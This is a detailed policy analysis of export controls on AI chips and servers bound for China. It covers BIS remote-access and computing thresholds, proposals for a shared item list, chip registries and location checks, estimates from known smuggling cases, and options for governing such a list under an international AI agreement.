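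BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Unlinked sites appear to count separately, so a Chinese company might be able to rent 700 H100s at each of two such sites without a licence. Training one model across both sites would probably link them, but the company could run finished models at each site without linking them.

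The duty also continues after delivery. For example, a data centre in Frankfurt that bought accelerators for a German bank would need a licence to rent them to a Chinese developer if the rental exceeded the limit, even if it had bought them second-hand. American export rules usually exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but this control has no such exemption.

Data centres that were already providing more than the limit when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements are contestable. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so the details could still change.

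A description of the chips cannot always show whether remote access to them requires a licence, because the remote-access rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. A Chinese video-app company may therefore rent 1,000 H100s abroad to choose which clips its users see, but it needs a licence to train a language model on the same machines.

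The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is based on location and covers transfers within those countries as well as shipments to them. A company in São Paulo that sells a used H100 server to another Brazilian company needs an American licence. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Since American cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, this exemption may cover a large share of the hardware going to the five countries.

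BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. They could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export control system. The EU's ban on selling goods under two CHPL codes to Kyrgyzstan works in a similar way, though the EU imposed it only after long negotiations.

### Controls outside the United States

Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement before the American rule. Since July 2025, anyone who exports high-performance AI chips of American origin from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, has needed a strategic trade permit and has had to notify the government at least 30 days ahead. The requirement covers only chips of American origin, so it does not apply to an equally powerful Huawei chip.

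Taiwan restricts exports by recipient as well as by type of good. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, the Chinese foundry, to the list of companies for which Taiwanese exporters need a permit. The listing matters because Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's accelerators. However, a sale to an unlisted shell company would not trigger this requirement.

The EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea base their controls largely on lists agreed by the 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. The shared entry for fast computers, 4A003.b, uses a measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, a precision that weather models and nuclear simulations need but AI mostly doesn't.

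An eight-H100 server scores about 80 or more on this measure, above the threshold of 70. Nvidia's newer B300 chip has very little 64-bit capacity, so an eight-chip B300 server scores less than 10, although it is far more powerful for AI. A country that relied only on the shared entry would control the older server but not the newer one.

Governments can add their own entries to their export control lists. The EU's November 2025 update included some advanced computing chips and assemblies, and the UK and Japan have added quantum computers and chipmaking technology. South Korea matters most for HBM, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it. The American rule of December 2024 covers their HBM because they use American technology, whether or not South Korea has an equivalent control. The Wassenaar Arrangement is unlikely to adopt a common TPP threshold, because it decides by consensus and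 Russia is a member.

### Who would find a list useful

Exporters differ widely in what they know. Nvidia, AMD and the large server makers calculate the TPP of their own products, so they would learn nothing about the goods from a list. They also have plenty of advice about buyers. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* identifies eight new warning signs in the December 2024 rule. BIS published more in May 2025, including a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space for the servers it ordered. An exporter can check a data centre's claim to have this capacity, since a hundred servers with eight H100s each can draw about a megawatt before cooling.

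The company in São Paulo, by contrast, may never have heard of ECCN 3A090, and Nvidia may not know that the server is for sale. A list in Portuguese with model names and a plain threshold would show the seller that it should ask about a licence. The number of such sellers will grow as data centres replace their first large purchases of accelerators.

Freight forwarders see the goods' description, customs code, weight and route. They can already notice a buyer who changes the delivery address at the last minute, but "computer server" under customs code 8471.50 could describe an AI server or an ordinary one. A list could add typical weights and prices. An eight-H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and has sold for roughly $300,000, while an ordinary server might weigh 30 kilograms and cost $10,000. A large storage server can be just as heavy, so a heavy shipment is only a reason to ask what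 is inside. The list would not help with single cards carried in hand luggage, because no forwarder handles them.

For banks, a list would be useful mainly when an invoice names the product. Model names are easier to search for than customs codes, which trade documents often omit. Rented computing involves no goods to name, but the size of the payments may help. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100, renting 760 of them costs about $1.1 million a month. A bank that saw a Chinese developer paying a Malaysian data centre more than that could ask about a licence. To do so, the bank would need to know the remote-access limit and a typical rental price, which a list of goods would not normally include.

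Customs officers outside the United States probably have the most to gain from a shared list, because their HS codes do not single out accelerators. A motivated government can stop particular chips without one. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites reports that Chinese customs temporarily stopped clearing H200s in January 2026. Those shipments were presumably labelled honestly, but an officer in a transit state has the harder task of finding accelerators declared as something else.

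A shipment may be legal even when an officer correctly identifies the server in it. American exporters give the control number and any licence number in their filings to the US government, but foreign officers do not normally see those filings. A list would therefore work much better with a contact point that could confirm a licence within hours. Otherwise officers would either hold lawful shipments for days or learn to accept any document that looked like a licence.

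Data-centre operators know what they own and who pays them. Their difficulty under the November rule is finding out who ultimately controls a customer, which no item list would reveal. A list could help with the arithmetic, however, if it published an official TPP for each product. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese customer 72 eight-H100 servers and one GB200 NVL72 rack:

(576 × 15,800) + (72 × 40,000) ≈ 11.98 million

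The customer is just below the limit, and one more H100 server would take it over.

### The case for common codes and data

The strongest reason for a list is that the existing rules do not describe the same goods. Malaysia's permit requirement depends on American origin, Taiwan's depends partly on the recipient, and the shared international entry measures the wrong kind of computing power. With a common definition, a Malaysian officer and a German exporter could discuss the same server without first working out how each country's rules classify it. The definition would also cover Chinese accelerators, as any agreement that included China would have to.

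A shared list would also help focus inspections, but this benefit is more modest. Officers in the five countries that BIS named already have a reason to look for accelerators, while officers elsewhere, including on routes smugglers have not yet tried, may not know what to look for. A list would be an inexpensive way to help prepare them, though they would still need training and time to open crates.

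Comparable trade data could be more useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Malaysia records 4,900 listed servers arriving in a year and 300 leaving, while its data centre operators declare 4,200 new ones. That leaves 400 servers unaccounted for, or 3,200 accelerators if each server holds eight. Some might be in warehouses, but inspectors would know how many to look for. Malaysia cannot make this calculation from ordinary trade statistics, because tariff code 8471.50 also covers servers without accelerators.

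Trade data on AI hardware may be hard to publish because there are so few traders. Statistics offices often withhold figures when one or two companies account for nearly all trade under a code, since publishing them would reveal those companies' sales. Governments would probably have to exchange the data confidentially, so outside researchers could not check it as they have checked the CHPL figures.

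### Control at the source

Opponents of a list can argue that governments should concentrate on the few companies that make the hardware. Russia's suppliers can buy a voltage converter from thousands of traders, but TSMC makes almost every advanced accelerator, and its staff know much more about a chip than a customs officer does.

Since *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS has built on this advantage by requiring chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre accelerators. BIS (2026) described three ways to overcome the presumption, which depend on approved designers, approved packaging companies or authorised designers. Under the 2025 version, a trusted packaging company could also confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An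 H100 has 80 billion, so a false customs description would not hide it. The November rule narrowed these options according to where the designer or its parent company is based.

Chip companies can impose conditions too. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese. A partner that ignored the quota would risk losing future supply. But a quota is a poor substitute for a limit on size. If the quota applies to capacity, a partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the limit in the November rule.

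High prices also make individual checks affordable. Mayer Brown reported that the US budget for 2026 set aside at least $10 million to enforce restrictions on 3A090 chips and related technology. That is about the price of 33 servers with eight H100s each, so preventing one large diversion would justify that spending.

Control at the source weakens after the first sale. Nvidia may know which distributor bought a server but not who bought it from the distributor, and it has little influence over the owner of a five-year-old machine. This approach also leaves decisions to the governments of the countries where the main companies are based. The US government, for example, unilaterally relaxed its policy on H200s in January 2026. States that had joined an AI agreement would want a definition that no single member could change, and they would need to apply it to Chinese factories as well as TSMC.

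### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each accelerator's serial number, owner and location. The maker would enter the chip when it left the factory, and each seller would report the next owner. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and compare the machines with the record. If 50 of 1,000 registered chips were missing, an inspector who checked 60 serial numbers at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap:

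1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

This assumes that the owner cannot borrow chips for the day of the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, similarly objects to "periodic" inspections because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrive. Short-notice visits would reduce the problem.

A location check can run between inspection visits. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 8 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 800 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip has moved, because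 networks are often congested. The method also fails if someone extracts the key. A smuggler can keep the chip offline, although a missing reply would be a reason to inspect.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require such measures. In the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), facility inspections or company attestations could satisfy the bill in place of a location signal. Attestations would add little, because smugglers already sign customer certificates.

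The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster's account is the only evidence for the claim.

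The bill has since come closer to becoming law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach three chip measures to the annual defence bill, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released a text that would add chip-tracking requirements, give Congress power over advanced chip exports and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House had not yet voted on it.

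| | Shared list | Registry | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information it provides | Whether an item is of a controlled kind | Who should have a particular chip, and where | Roughly how far a chip is from a trusted server |
| Chips already sold | Covered at once | Covered if their owners register them | Covered if an update can add the check |
| Loose HBM | Covered | Possible, but there are millions of stacks | Not covered |
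| Main way round it | Describe the goods falsely | Swap labels or report false sales | Keep the chip offline or extract its key |
| Main cost | Officers' time | Records of every sale | Secure software and trusted servers |

For finished accelerators, a working registry or location check would be more useful than a list, because it could show that a particular chip had gone missing. Both would still need a definition of the chips they cover. If the parties to an AI agreement adopted either system, they could use the same definition at the border.

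Loose HBM stacks cannot respond to a location signal until someone packages them with a processor, and the remote-access rule does not cover HBM. Once a distributor has resold the stacks, customs officers may be the last people able to stop them before they become part of an accelerator.

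## Testing an AI hardware list against known smuggling

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought chips with the computing power of several hundred thousand H100s into China. A shared list would have helped in some known cases, mainly those where the smugglers lied only slightly about the goods. It would have added very little when a front company bought servers openly.

### How many chips smugglers move

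Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from what journalists and prosecutors have found. The CNAS estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). Its model multiplies the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but they call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

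Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has largely replaced that estimate. It covers smuggling up to the end of 2025 and counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's computing power counts as two. Its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If that is right, smuggling supplied roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached this figure using two estimates. The first starts at the point where chips leave the legal supply chain. Indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025 allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of them. One involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of these at Megaspeed's sites.

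Some allegations may be false, and some chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduces the total. It then scales the result up to allow for smuggling that nobody detected. This step matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China. The total then depends on the share of smuggling that has come to light:

150,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000

150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000

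150,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,500,000

These are Epoch AI's low, middle and high detection rates, and they reproduce most of the spread in its diversion estimate, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The middle rate rests partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

The second estimate starts from the black market in China and uses the CNAS method. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Its median for the whole period is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first estimate.

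The close agreement between the two estimates is only mildly reassuring, because both draw on the same few news investigations and some cases appear in both. Epoch AI averaged them, which made the combined range narrower than either original range, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also cites an estimate of 452,000 by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, but Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, so it is a weak check.

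Trade statistics provide a better test. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) covers a seizure of 30 servers worth about $407,000 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 7,900 servers, or 63,000 accelerators if each server held eight.

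Some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures as an export to China.

### Six cases

The cases below happened or came to light in 2025 and 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes a seizure in June, four months before the one that Fortune covered. Two American cases, Operation Gatekeeper and Super Micro, rest on charging documents. The US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025, and California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips* gives further details. In the Super Micro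 case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Maryland agency's copy of the official announcement. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments in trade records from 2023 to 2025. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report about Chinese engineers who used servers in Malaysia.

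A code-based list succeeds here if the declared description points to one of the customs codes in the sample entry for accelerators. A threshold-based list succeeds if the paperwork or an ordinary inspection of the goods would reveal a chip above the threshold.

| Case | Declared as | Route | Code-based list | Threshold-based list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 servers, June 2026 | "Computer components" | Through Kuala Lumpur airport to another Asian country | Yes, if it included 8473.30 | Only if someone opened the shipment |
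| 30 servers, October 2026 | Electric components | From one Asian country to another through the same airport | Probably not | Only if someone opened the shipment |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Adapters, adapter modules or contactor controllers, with a fake brand on the chips | From US warehouses to mainland China and Hong Kong | Perhaps for adapters, not for contactor controllers | No, because the real labels were gone |
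| Super Micro | Apparently servers, with false documents | From the United States to a front company, then through brokers to China | Yes, but so would any honest sale | Yes, but so would any honest sale |
| 50 shipments found by C4ADS | The chips' own names | Through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China | Yes, along with much ordinary trade | Yes |
| Servers used in Malaysia | No AI hardware to declare | Engineers flew in with data on hard drives | No | No |

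Malaysian officials believe one syndicate was behind both airport shipments. After it lost servers described as computer components, it apparently chose a description further from the truth. Two seizures are too few to establish a pattern, but a published list of codes would give every smuggler the same reason to change descriptions.

In the Super Micro case, nobody needed help to recognise the goods. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. A seller who asked about the company's buildings and electricity supply could have noticed this. Dummy servers can fool an inspector who only counts machines, but they would fail a check of serial numbers against the maker's records, unless the smugglers had also moved the labels onto them.

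The shipments that C4ADS found were the easiest to catch, since the records named restricted chips. The research group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) had used the same method to find six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. A list with product names would work well for shipments described this honestly. But the 50 shipments that C4ADS found were worth only $13.4 million, about half a per cent of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case. Small traders may have named the chips because they didn't know they had anything to hide.

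The test also makes any list look more effective than it is, because the table includes only smuggling that somebody discovered, not cases where a false description went undetected.

The CHPL itself was in force in the case of Russia. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If the chips travelled in servers declared as such, they fell under 8471.50, a Tier 3.A code, and could account for much of the surge in India's Tier 3.A sales to Russia in mid-2024. The trade would then have been visible in statistics under that code, but only after the servers had arrived.

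### A screening calculation

Even a check that works fairly well produces mostly false alarms when smuggling is rare. All the inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 100,000 shipments a year move under a broad customs code and that smugglers are diverting 500 of them. A check of buyers, routes and prices catches 60 per cent of the diverted shipments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others:

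Correct alerts = 0.60 × 500 = 300

False alerts = 0.05 × 99,500 = 4,975

Officers would get 5,275 alerts, of which only about 6 per cent would be correct. If a technical threshold or a list of products narrowed the description to 5,000 shipments, including the same 500 diverted ones, the same check would produce 525 alerts, of which 57 per cent would be correct. At two hours per alert, the time needed to investigate them would fall from 10,550 hours to 1,050.

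The narrower description does not catch any more smuggling. It could catch less, because smugglers could declare their goods as something else. The last column assumes that smugglers disguise 200 of the 500 diverted shipments this way and that officers do not check the category they falsely declare.

| | Broad code | Narrower description | Narrower description, with 200 shipments disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
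| Shipments checked | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| Diverted shipments among them | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Correct alerts | 300 | 300 | 180 |
| False alerts | 4,975 | 225 | 225 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 6% | 57% | 44% |
| Diverted shipments missed, out of 500 | 200 | 200 | 320 |

An office that judged the list by the share of correct alerts would rate the last column far above the first, even though smugglers got 120 more shipments through in it. This is another reason to open some randomly chosen shipments outside the listed categories.

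The calculation also assumes that the check works equally well on both groups. Many honest buyers of AI servers are new companies placing very large orders in Southeast Asia, so they may look more like smugglers than honest buyers of ordinary chips do. If the check wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the honest shipments in the narrower group, there would be 1,200 alerts and only a quarter would be correct.

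The assumed rate of one diverted shipment in 200 is at least plausible. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* reports that Hong Kong imported $61.2 billion of processors and controllers (HS code 8542.31) in 2023. That was a fifth of the world total, so world imports were about $300 billion. The gap in the Malaysian server statistics averages $1.6 billion a year, or roughly half a per cent of world imports. The comparison is crude because it sets servers against chips and uses value instead of the number of shipments.

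### How the list could fail, and how anyone would know

Seizures could fall because smuggling had fallen or because smugglers had found a way round the list, so governments would need other data to judge whether the list was working.

Misdeclaration can show up in trade statistics because the exporter has a reason to lie that the importer lacks. Selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so a Chinese importer can declare a server as a server, though the same machine may have left Malaysia as an electric component. If the list only led smugglers to describe goods less accurately, recorded exports of listed goods to China would fall while China's recorded imports stayed the same, widening the gap that Juniewicz found. This test works only if China keeps publishing detailed statistics, which Russia stopped doing after its invasion of Ukraine.

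Smugglers could also move to parts that the list left out. The Wire China describes an order by Hao Global, a company in the Gatekeeper investigation, for 300 Nvidia baseboards worth $55.6 million. Hao Global told the seller, Lenovo, that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. A baseboard holds eight accelerators but lacks the rest of the server, so a list of complete servers would have missed the order. If smugglers made this shift, baseboard imports would rise in countries with no factories to build them into servers. China might also import more server cases and processors without accelerators.

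A new transit state is easy to spot in trade data, but the increase in trade is hard to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of that growth was probably legitimate, because Malaysia was rapidly building data centres. Growth would be more suspicious in a country where electricity companies were not connecting new data centres. Smugglers already have alternatives to Malaysia. C4ADS traced shipments through Vietnam and India, and the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes an alleged plan to send chips through Thailand.

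Epoch AI publishes a database that could help to spot the next smuggling route. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI computing power ends up, and about 10 per cent has gone to China since 2022, including chips made there. A country that imported far more computing power than is known to be running there would deserve a closer look.

Rented computing would not show up in customs data. In the case that Fortune relayed, the engineers planned to take finished AI models back to China and leave the chips in Malaysia. The Malaysian government investigated and found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips, according to The Straits Times. That finding is consistent with Fortune's account, because renting the servers did not require smuggling chips.

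*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. Chinese companies certainly rent fewer than that, but this ceiling is nearly 14 times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. A list that made smuggling harder would make renting more attractive. Signs of a shift to renting would be a growing share of Chinese-owned customers at foreign data centres, and Chinese models that needed more computing power than their developers were known to own. The American licence requirement for large rentals could provide some of the customer data.

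Chinese buyers might also turn to domestic chips, although Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's. Smuggling would then fall even if the list had no effect. Legal imports can also reduce smuggling. According to Epoch AI, black-market demand seemed to fall in July 2025, when the United States again allowed sales of the H20. IFP notes that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026.

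Black-market prices could help distinguish between these explanations. If officers were stopping more chips, fewer would reach Chinese buyers and the price should rise. If buyers no longer wanted smuggled chips, both the number smuggled and the price should fall. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more in 2024 than chips bought legally in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks, not months. Enforcement was evidently not a serious obstacle at that time. If a list introduced now works, the price gap between smuggled and legal chips should widen or waits should lengthen within a year or two, after allowing for shortages that also affect legal buyers.

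The last failure would hurt innocent buyers. Cautious sellers will refuse too many customers, because they lose only one order by turning away an honest start-up but may be prosecuted for supplying a smuggler. In the screening example, even the narrower description produces 225 false alerts, and a seller might drop all of those buyers without investigating.

Something similar may be happening in Malaysia without any list. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) quotes bankers as saying in November 2026 that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled. The article links the sector's worries to both the smuggling investigations and possible American controls, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. If a list had this effect, sales to small and first-time buyers would fall across a whole country, even to companies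 with no warning signs. Some of those buyers might order from Huawei instead. Governments could detect the problem by asking sellers to report how many orders they refused and why.

### Cheap parts and costly servers

Russia's suppliers can spread thousands of cheap components over hundreds of parcels, so a single parcel matters little. AI hardware is far more concentrated in individual shipments. The 72 servers that Malaysia seized in June would hold 576 accelerators if each had eight, enough for 36 clusters at the limit of 16 H100s in the draft agreement by Scher and his colleagues. One successful inspection of AI hardware can therefore achieve much more than one of microcontrollers.

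High purchase prices also make seizures hurt. If a smuggler has no other costs and faces no punishment, the business breaks even when officers seize this share of the goods:

Break-even seizure rate = 1 − (purchase price ÷ resale price)

Epoch AI lists one deal in which servers that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million, and another in which $180 million of hardware sold for $230 million. The first deal would break even if officers seized 51 per cent of the goods, and the second if they seized 22 per cent. Trade in a $4 microcontroller that sold for $16 would stay profitable until they seized 75 per cent. The check in the screening example, which catches 60 per cent, would therefore make both server deals unprofitable but not the microcontroller trade. Smugglers could raise their prices, but their customers would then get fewer chips for their money.

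Servers are also easier than capacitors to track after the sale, because they need power, cooling and sometimes the maker's engineers. These needs create opportunities for checks, but the checks have to be done well. One broker's order for 2,400 H100s was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. The visit apparently did not stop the smuggling, since Epoch AI counts the order as smuggled and excludes attempts known to have failed.

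Large profits can also make enforcement harder. A smuggler who makes $53 million on a single deal can afford front companies, false labels and dummy servers, which would not be worth the expense for a box of microcontrollers. Grunewald and Fist calculated that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year. BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia.

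So much money can also tempt people inside the industry. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). An insider at a chip company may know which checks the company makes, and a list would not help against someone who already knew the goods were controlled.

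Evidence is also harder to get in China. Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody there has Ukraine's incentive to expose smuggled parts, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate there. A server that reaches a Chinese data centre may run for years without any outsider reading its serial number.

Those years of use may be the most important difference. Russia destroys its components when it fires a missile and has to replace them, so controls that slow the supply can reduce the number of missiles. Smuggled servers accumulate even when controls slow the supply. Suppose smugglers send 50 servers a month, each with eight accelerators, and customs officers stop 60 per cent of them. Twenty servers a month still get through, so after two years the buyer has 480 servers and 3,840 accelerators, 240 times the limit in Scher's draft. An agreement with a limit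 that low would need some way to find the servers that customs officers missed.

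## Who would write and update the list under an AI agreement

The CHPL has no treaty behind it, no secretariat and no voting rule. This works for a list aimed at Russia, which has no say in it. The members of an AI agreement would list goods they make and own themselves, so they would need rules for proposing items, settling disputes and changing the list.

### How the four partners run the CHPL

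The partners revise the list when their officials agree it needs revising. Each government publishes its copy on its own schedule, so the copies can differ for a while. In September 2023 the UK added the seven new codes five days before BIS did, according to Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions enforcement around the world updated common high priority items lists*. A copy can also contain its own mistakes. The UK once had to correct the code for radio and television parts in its copy.

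Two wider groups, the G7 and the Export Enforcement Five (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States), help to spread the list. In February 2023 the G7 created an Enforcement Coordination Mechanism for its Russia sanctions, and that September it added a sub-working group on export controls, whose members share research and the results of their operations. The G7's *Preventing Russian Export Control and Sanctions Evasion* (2024) recommends the 50 codes to exporters. The copy of the list in the Export Enforcement Five's joint guide has only 45 codes and omits the machine tools, so an exporter who relied on it would not know that machining centres were a priority.

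This informality made the list quick to build. It grew from nine codes to fifty in nine months, and no parliament had to ratify anything. But nobody has to review it either, and BIS says only that the list "may be updated periodically". Weaker coordination may help explain why it has stayed the same for so long. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of a chapter in the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook, reports that Western governments' arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated in 2025 because American policy changed. This is only indirect evidence about the CHPL, because it concerns embargoes on weapons.

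The list's reach is limited because China, which now supplies most of Russia's imports of listed goods, did not join. A more formal arrangement would have done little to change that, since China does not support the sanctions. As a member, it could also have objected to listing goods that its companies were selling to Russia. The partners could act quickly partly because they wanted the same thing. The members of an AI agreement that included both the United States and China would not have that advantage.

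### A club of supplier states

The arrangement closest to the CHPL would be a group of the places that make AI hardware and its production equipment, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Any member could propose an item. A member that disagreed could not formally block the item and would only leave it out of its own copy of the list, but production is so concentrated that this could amount to a veto. For example, South Korea makes most of the world's HBM, and if it refused to list HBM, the other members' lists would not by themselves oblige Korean customs officers to look for it.

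The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows how such a club can develop. It began in 1975, when seven governments, including the Soviet Union's, met in London the year after India exploded a nuclear device. According to the group's own history, in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), it published its "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment in 1978. It was then inactive until 1991, although its guidelines stayed in place. In 1992 it added a second list, for goods with both nuclear and other uses, after evidence emerged that a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought such goods and built trigger-list items from them.

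The group now has 48 members, including China and Russia, and still has no secretariat. Japan distributes its papers, the United States runs its information system, and Germany hosts its website. Each member decides on its own exports. If one refuses to export a dual-use item, it notifies the others, and they must consult it before approving the same kind of sale. This rule limits the damage from a disagreement without requiring a court.

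The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a change to the lists. In 2011 it agreed on stricter guidelines for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, seven years after discussions began. Horner's *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports* reports that members had produced a "clean text" two and a half years before they agreed. The group can also act faster, between its annual meetings. Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Understandings Reached* reproduces an American rule that mentions a decision the group made this way in December 2009, by "silent approval". Under a procedure of this kind, a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. Members keep their veto, but they have to use it openly and on time, and cannot stop a proposal by failing to reply.

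An AI hardware club would start with perhaps five members and would probably work much faster than the nuclear group does today. Outsiders would also complain, as they have about the nuclear group, that suppliers are using the list to deprive other countries of technology. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates might cooperate less with a list they had no part in writing.

### A technical body with China as a member

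An agreement that included China would probably need a permanent staff of engineers to propose entries and a council of governments to adopt them. Much would depend on which decisions a single government could block.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a warning for an AI agreement. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War regime through which Western countries controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. Like the CHPL, COCOM was aimed at outsiders. Its members dissolved it in 1994 and admitted Russia to the talks on a successor in September 1995, according to the arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). The founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state" and that members take all decisions by consensus.

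Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russia has therefore had a veto over a list that other members want to use against it. SIPRI reports that Russia has stopped several additions. Russia has also held up new members, including Montenegro, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). Members still agree on some changes. In 2025 they updated the entries for lasers and imaging sensors, and deleted some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

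Other members have responded by adopting the blocked items in their own laws. The EU's September 2026 update included commitments that its member states had accepted within the Wassenaar Arrangement beyond the agreed list, and added some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). WorldECR (2024) reported that American and European officials have also discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia.

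This workaround would be much less useful in an AI agreement. If China blocked an item, the other parties could still control their own exports of it, but they could not require China to count the ones it made. The United States could also block an entry covering a new Nvidia product. In either case, "minus one" would mean losing one of the two countries the agreement most needed.

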